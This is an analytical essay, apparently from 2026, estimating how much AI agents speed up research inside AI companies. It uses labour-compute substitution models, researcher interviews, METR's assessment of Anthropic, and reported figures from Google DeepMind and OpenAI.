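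In the illustrative week, Tadepalli's whole range for σ moves the speedup only from 1.98 to 2.34. The uncertainty matters much more for forecasts of nearly complete automation. If AI speeds up a share f of the work without limit and σ is below 1, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1/(1−σ). With 90% of the work automated, that limit is 10 under Amdahl's law (σ = 0), 100 at σ = 0.5, and about 370 at σ = 0.61.

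A single σ is also a simplification. It may be fairly high between running experiments and choosing them, and much lower between writing code and understanding results, like the 0.25 for generated code and human review. A better estimate would group the activities and give each group its own σ, but that would require several unknown numbers instead of one.

Companies could get some of these numbers from timesheets. Before AI, the illustrative researcher spends 3.2 hours coding for every hour of coordination. Once coding is four times as fast, the ratio should be 0.8 if σ is 0, 1.6 if it is 0.5, and still 3.2 if it is 1. A company that had surveyed the same people before and after they began using agents could estimate σ from the change in this ratio. It would also need to know how much faster coding had become, which people are bad at judging.

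### Working time and waiting time

An agent that monitors a training run saves researchers working time, but it shortens the project's calendar time only by preventing interruptions, because the computation still has to finish.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, seven of them spent working and three spent waiting for results needed to continue. If AI makes the work 1.98 times as fast, the seven weeks shrink to about three and a half and the project takes 6.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.53. Even if the work took no time, the three weeks of waiting would remain, so the maximum speedup is 3.3.

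Waiting also makes σ matter less. Raising σ from 0 to 2 increases the speedup of the human work by 47%, from 1.98 to 2.91, but increases the project's speedup by only 21%, from 1.53 to 1.85.

### Getting more out of the same chips

The most obvious remedy is to work on something else while waiting. Suppose each project needs seven days of a researcher's work and three days on her team's chips. If she always has another project to turn to, she loses no time waiting and finishes one project every seven days. With AI, she finishes one about every three and a half days, which is the full speedup of 1.98, although each project still takes about six and a half days from start to finish.

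The chips set the limit. They used to be busy three days out of seven, or 43% of the time, and now they are busy 85% of the time. Once her work is 2.33 times as fast as it originally was, the chips are always busy and the team completes one project every three days, so speeding up her work further only makes the queue for the chips longer.

Running projects in parallel also can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. If each of five such experiments takes a week, the series takes five weeks, no matter how many other projects the company runs.

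Smaller tests help with both problems, since a test that needs a tenth of the compute either finishes sooner or leaves room for nine others. Coding is most of the work in a small experiment, so agents should make small experiments especially easy to run. But some methods only work at a large scale. In *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson considers it a crux of the whole debate about runaway improvement whether the important advances show up in small models or whether it takes a lot of compute to see that they work.

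Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, which earlier analyses mostly ignored. Cunningham and colleagues note that this pattern may reflect what companies looked for. Companies have been building ever larger models, so they had good reason to seek methods that suit large models, and they might have found others if they had looked. But if the pattern comes from the methods themselves, a company with brilliant AI researchers and no new chips might discover excellent algorithms that it could neither test properly nor use.

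The remaining way to get more from the same chips is to choose experiments better and stop hopeless ones early, which depends on research judgement. This gain is also limited. If a perfect judge would have skipped four out of five of a company's experiments, better judgement can make its chips at most five times as productive.

### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) examines how far these remedies could go. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that each employee at their company had been replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour in total. In this scenario, compute for experiments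 and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

The researchers estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken under these conditions, and how quickly the company would make several years' worth of normal progress. The speedups of overall progress in the table come from their answers. For example, one researcher expected three years of normal progress to take two years, a speedup of 1.5.

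| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress | Gain if experiments never had bugs | Gain from smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over 3 years of normal progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 over 60 years | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
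| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years, 5 to 10 over 10 | 5% | 15 to 20% |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20, and all five researchers stressed their uncertainty. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the 900-fold increase in labour.

Most of them thought the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more people proposing experiments would not help much. Another said that abundant labour could improve many things, from the choice of data to the design of the model, but that testing each change would still require compute.

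They disagreed about how much waste there was to remove. One thought that designing experiments nearly perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get at choosing experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case AI could gain a lot by running more of the valuable kind. Estimates of the benefit from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to a hundredfold. The pessimists said companies already schedule their chips very carefully, while the optimist blamed poor communication and teams pursuing their own interests.

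Bugs may matter less than they seem to, because researchers usually try a large experiment at a small scale first and remove most of the mistakes there. But one researcher wanted to count a misguided question as a bug, since a run that tests the wrong thing wastes as much compute as one with a coding error. The gap between the large and small figures in the table may partly reflect different ideas of what a bug is.

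The researchers disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3 over a longer stretch of progress, which would make sense if the easy improvements run out and the rest need more compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise. A company might need time to reorganise around its new workforce, or abundant labour might lead to a new approach to AI that makes the old experiments unnecessary.

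Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews predate agents that can do much research work, so the answers weren't based on experience with them. The scenario is also generous, because real agents need chips that could otherwise run experiments.

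### How far labour can replace compute

Compute limits research differently from a slow activity like coordination. When coding gets faster, the researcher can spend the hours she saves on coordination, but she can't turn them into chips. A different version of the substitution formula therefore applies when the amount of compute is fixed and only labour grows:

research speedup = (w × m^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − w)^(σ/(σ−1))

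In this formula, m is how many times more labour there is, σ is the elasticity between labour and compute, and w is the weight of labour. In the table, labour and compute each have a weight of one half.

| σ | Speedup with twice the labour | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
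| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | About 300 | No limit |

Forethought's range of 2 to 20 corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. This comparison is rough because the speedup also depends on the weight given to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At σ = 1, 900 times the labour gives a speedup of 30 with a weight of one half, but about 10 with a weight of one third.

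In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices AI companies made. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher. The more easily compute can replace people, the larger that increase will be. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated how much compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

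The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, was 2.58, which would make them very good substitutes. A second version of the model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

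Over the decade, companies shifted their research budgets from wages towards compute, and the two versions lead to opposite interpretations of that shift. The price of compute per calculation fell a lot, and spending a growing share of the budget on something that is getting cheaper suggests that it can replace other things. But if compute is priced per near-frontier experiment, its price rose faster than wages, and the growing share suggests that companies can't do without it.

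Both estimates have serious problems, so splitting the difference between them wouldn't give a reliable answer. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Choosing the wrong constant wouldn't matter if the true ratio was fixed, but both estimates could be off if it changed over time. The near-frontier version is affected most, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which explains some of the very close fit.

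Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That ratio of nine to one is very different from the earlier one to three, though the definitions may differ. According to *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, experiments use so much compute partly because they test whether algorithms work at scale.

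The high estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress, yet they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

### Arguments for weaker bottlenecks

Epoch AI had earlier argued for a low limit on the speedup, using a σ of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. With labour and compute weighted equally, this value means that unlimited labour would make AI software improve only about six times as fast. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a limit below tenfold implausible and thinks σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1.

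Some of his reasons concern the economic estimates. Factories' ratios of labour to capital typically vary by about a factor of two in the data, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or having them think faster. And they mostly cover short periods. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, the workers get in each other's way at first, but the factory can later reorganise to make use of them, and AI researchers might reorganise in days.

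Davidson's other reasons are specific to AI. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and these have grown along with the models. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, but algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about what would happen if compute were fixed, because researchers had more chips every year of that decade.

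A commenter on Davidson's essay objected to the formula itself. In the commenter's example, the only AI researcher in the world is Bob, who has today's chips but thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Using the manufacturing figure, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold. This is absurd, because today's AI companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The ceiling depends on how well labour and compute are balanced at the start, and the equal weights in the table are only an assumption about that balance.

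Davidson still thinks a hard limit is possible. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that AI could improve its own software enough within a year, without more hardware, to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### The evidence from 2026

Newer work has not settled the value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that the ideal test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

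The survey would have trouble distinguishing the values of σ that matter. With equal weights, doubling the researchers gives a speedup of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 if it is 1, and no manager can judge progress that finely. With 900 times the labour, the same two values give speedups of 2 and 30. A useful test would therefore need to change labour by much more than a factor of two, which is easier with agents than with people. Ho and Whitfill had already made the general case for experiments in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), arguing that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

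Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute and models only the chips that run AI researchers. Even these chips can slow research, because a fixed number of them has to do more work as AI learns more kinds of task. Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if the AI also takes less compute to run. With compute and staff fixed, progress accelerated in a self-sustaining way in 49% of simulations across the published range of each input. Including the wait for experiments would presumably lower that figure.

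In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments each, on average, than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported the figure as experiments per researcher, but that group also includes people who may never run an experiment. The difference could matter if agents help more people run their first few experiments, because these newcomers would lower the average per active experimenter even as the total number of experiments rose.

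OpenAI could publish experiments per GPU-hour to separate the effect of agents from that of its growing compute. If each experimenter had twice the compute and ran two and a half times as many experiments, experiments per GPU-hour would have risen by only 25%, and smaller experiments could explain that increase. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

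That August, an unplanned test suggested that researchers had no shortage of experiments to run. OpenAI restricted where people could work with its Astra model after signs emerged that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If a lack of ideas or code had been holding researchers back, more of those chips would probably have stood idle. However, the new experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced, and the figures cover only one kind of training.

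Agents increasingly compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company did not say how large the share was, so it may still be small. If the share keeps growing, each additional agent will leave less compute for the experiments that the agents are supposed to prepare.

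## Comparing the estimates with speedups measured inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all released evidence about how much AI was speeding up their research. The reported effects ranged from no significant speedup to roughly a doubling. Most of this evidence concerns how fast models improve, whereas calculations from time shares and activity speedups estimate how fast people get work done.

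The illustrative forty-hour week gave an overall speedup of 1.98 in researchers' work, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Although the two figures are close, the second doesn't confirm the first, because doubling the speed of researchers' work should speed up the models' progress by much less than a factor of two.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

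METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

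The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index can put old and new models on one scale by estimating both how hard the benchmarks are and how capable the models are.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that there was no lasting change in pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that harder to believe, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

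The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Going from 80% to 90% on a test is a larger improvement if the newly solved tasks are much harder than the others. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

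Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this conclusion partly on evidence that isn't public.

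### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said AI had led people to try far more ideas, including experiments they once skipped because they took a day or two to code.

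The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled and a fifth of the increase has other causes, then without AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the speedup due to AI at 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

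AI sped up research mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be especially useful here because they are closer to researchers' work than benchmark scores are. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's analysis harder to check.

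Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so readers can't see how METR weighed a possible shortage of experiment compute.

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The result might have helped explain the acceleration, since moving compute from safety to capabilities could raise benchmark scores faster without any help from AI.

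### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read a private version that put the figure closer to two, with a central estimate just under it. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

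The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how fast its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an early November filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets its findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

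She may be right, but METR used a different baseline. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had sustained a faster pace earlier, doubling the slower pace wouldn't meet the policy's test.

### Working back from progress to labour

Comparing METR's figure with an estimate based on time shares requires working out how much faster researchers must be working for models to improve 1.9 times as fast. Cotra starts by separating algorithms from training compute, because both improve models but researchers' work mainly affects the algorithms. If better algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they supplied two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra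 uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

Cotra next separates labour from experiment compute. She weights them equally and assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so four times the labour makes algorithms improve twice as fast. The labour speedup must therefore be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her final estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.

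The table applies her method, without that last adjustment, to METR's benchmark estimates, assuming that algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress and that AI labour caused all of the acceleration. The last column shows how quickly researchers would have to finish what used to be forty hours of work.

| Speedup of model progress | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of labour | Hours for the old week's work |
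|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 27.8 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 4.8 | 23 | 1.7 |

The illustrative week is near the bottom of this range. Its labour speedup of 1.98 would make algorithms improve 1.41 times as fast, and models only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

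If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the other causes alone would have made algorithms improve 1.36 times as fast, under the same assumptions. For the main estimate, AI then has to account for the remaining factor of 2.8/1.36, or 2.06, which requires a smaller labour speedup of about 4.2. This is still more than twice the speedup in the illustrative week.

A lower σ would raise the requirement further. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, even unlimited labour can't make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, so labour alone couldn't explain METR's main estimate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks compute could become a constraint somewhat later, and that progress might be much slower if researchers couldn't keep increasing the scale of training.

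### What Anthropic's staff report

Staff at Anthropic believe AI speeds them up more than the main estimate requires. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate of 10 surprisingly well.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the twelvefold answer is hard to take literally. As an overall speedup, it would mean finishing a 40-hour week's coding, reading, meetings and thinking in 3.3 hours. Respondents may have been thinking only of the tasks they use the model for, in which case 12 would be an activity speedup and would apply only to those tasks in the calculation.

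More formal surveys have also had problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey asking employees what the company's models could do. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

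A more precise question about productivity might help. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one reading, the claim means that Anthropic's AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. This definition matches the overall speedup in a time-share estimate because it includes the activities that AI doesn't help with. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

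The amount of code gives another rough check. Kwa calculated that if researchers merge eight times as much code, and each line is worth as much as before, each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Suppose coding takes 40% of the week both before and after AI, as it would at σ = 1. Eight times as much code then means that coding is eight times as fast, and the overall speedup is 8 to the power 0.4, or 2.3. If the extra code is less useful and the real gain is only fourfold, the overall speedup is 1.7. Both figures are much closer to the figure for the illustrative week than to the staff's figure of 12.

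### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its AI progress, though AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the news site Decrypt. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

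The 88% of changes that needed human help partly explain how AI can write most of the code without transforming research. If coding took 40% of the original week and all changes were the same size, the 12% that needed no help would be about 5% of the work, and removing them would make research 1.05 times as fast. AI also saves time on the other changes, but how much depends on whether people correct one line or rethink the whole approach.

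The index could stay steady even if AI saved researchers time. By Cotra's method, researchers who worked 1.5 times as fast would make models improve only about 1.1 times as fast, which would be very hard to detect in an index. If new ideas were becoming harder to find, AI's help might also have kept progress from slowing.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This seems to contradict the October finding, but he may have been talking about newer work, or may have meant that AI was important to progress that still followed the old trend. He gave no number or comparison with research done without AI, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index.

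### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has published a lot about how its researchers use agents, but not how much the agents speed up research. In October, the agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. That would be equivalent to having 6.7 times as many researchers if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time. But an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment or pursuing a bad approach, or it may do a person's day of work in ten minutes.

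In one survey, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months with the most advanced agents, which is closer to a measure of value. For a team of ten, this implies that six people with the agents are worth at least as much as ten without them, a labour gain of 1.67 times. The full gain from AI would be larger if the team would otherwise use older agents.

The trade may also make the agents look better than they are. A manager who has to give up four people will probably choose the four she would miss least. The remaining six also have more computing power each, so the team's research falls by less than 40%. With equal weights for labour and compute and σ = 1, six people on the same chips get 77% as much research done as ten, so the trade is worthwhile if the agents make the team's research at least about 1.3 times as fast. A team might also get through three months by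 putting off work it would eventually need those four people for.

OpenAI also has its own capability index. Such an index is more relevant than agents' running time because it measures the results of research, but it reflects the combined effect of everything the company does, including increasing its compute, which grew significantly in 2026. To estimate the speedup from AI based on a rise in the index, one would need to know how fast the models would have improved with the same chips and staff but without agents.

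### Whether AI-led work could produce the gain

Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August is the most direct link between the activity ratings and METR's result. If the 26% is a share of the hours people would need without AI, automating it could speed up the work at most 1.35-fold, which is too little to explain even a 1.9-fold speedup. The share has probably risen since August. Extending a straight line through the February and August figures puts it at about 34% in October, which raises the maximum speedup only to 1.5-fold.

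If the 26% is a share of current hours, AI-led work would have to be about 4.5 times as fast to make the whole job 1.9 times as fast. That seems plausible for tasks an agent completes from a broad request. But METR's 1.9 is a speedup of progress, which requires a larger speedup of labour. To reach a labour speedup of 4.2 without any other gains, AI-led work would have to be more than 13 times as fast.

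Most of the remaining work at Anthropic is at level 3, where an agent does large pieces under close direction. Suppose the percentages are shares of unaided hours, AI-led work takes a fifth of its original time, and the 10% of work below level 3 takes as long as before. For a labour speedup of 4.2, people would have to do the level 3 work more than seven times as fast as they would without AI. This is hard to believe if people still make the decisions and fit the pieces together.

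The illustrative week leads to a similar problem. A 1.9-fold speedup means finishing 40 hours of work in about 21. If AI helps only with coding and running experiments, it has to make them about seven times as fast. If it also gives the modest help with analysis and reading that the example assumes, 3.6 times is enough. A 4.2-fold speedup would mean finishing in 9.5 hours, but the activities other than coding and running experiments take 15 hours even with AI's help, so under Amdahl's law no improvement in coding agents could produce a speedup that large.

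### Possible explanations for the gap

Researchers may be doing a different mix of work. The researcher who told METR about trying ideas that people used to skip was describing substitution, which Amdahl's law leaves out. At σ = 1, the illustrative week reaches a labour speedup of 4.2 if coding and running experiments become about twelve times as fast. People would still spend 22 hours a week on these activities but would get about twelve times as much done. Reaching that speedup requires that the extra experiments are nearly as useful as σ = 1 implies and that the company has enough chips to run them.

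AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, seem to have driven the acceleration that Epoch AI found in several measures of AI progress. Davidson similarly attributes some of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, which yielded more progress for the same effort. Such discoveries can make models improve faster without saving researchers any time. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the labour speedup needed for METR's main estimate falls from 4.2 to about 2.2. The illustrative week gives nearly the same speedup at σ = 0.5.

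The benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. They consist mainly of well-specified tasks, and developers can train their models on similar, automatically marked tasks. However, such training would bias the comparison only if it raised scores more after October 2025 than before. Two simpler concerns are the slow baseline and the difficulty of placing the newest models on the scale, since models now solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks. If the true speedup of progress is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, researchers only need to work about 2.4 times as fast. The illustrative week gives this speedup at σ = 1, with no change to its activity speedups.

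In all these calculations, algorithms account for half of the earlier progress. If they accounted for two thirds, the labour speedup required for METR's main estimate, with 80% due to AI, would be about 3.4 instead of 4.2. Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas would raise the required speedup again.

The difference between Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's results may be real. Anthropic may use agents more heavily, or for work that matters more to its models. But the companies also used different indexes and baselines, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the same scores. An outside group could measure how much of the difference is real by applying one index to both companies' models, including unreleased ones, over the same dates.
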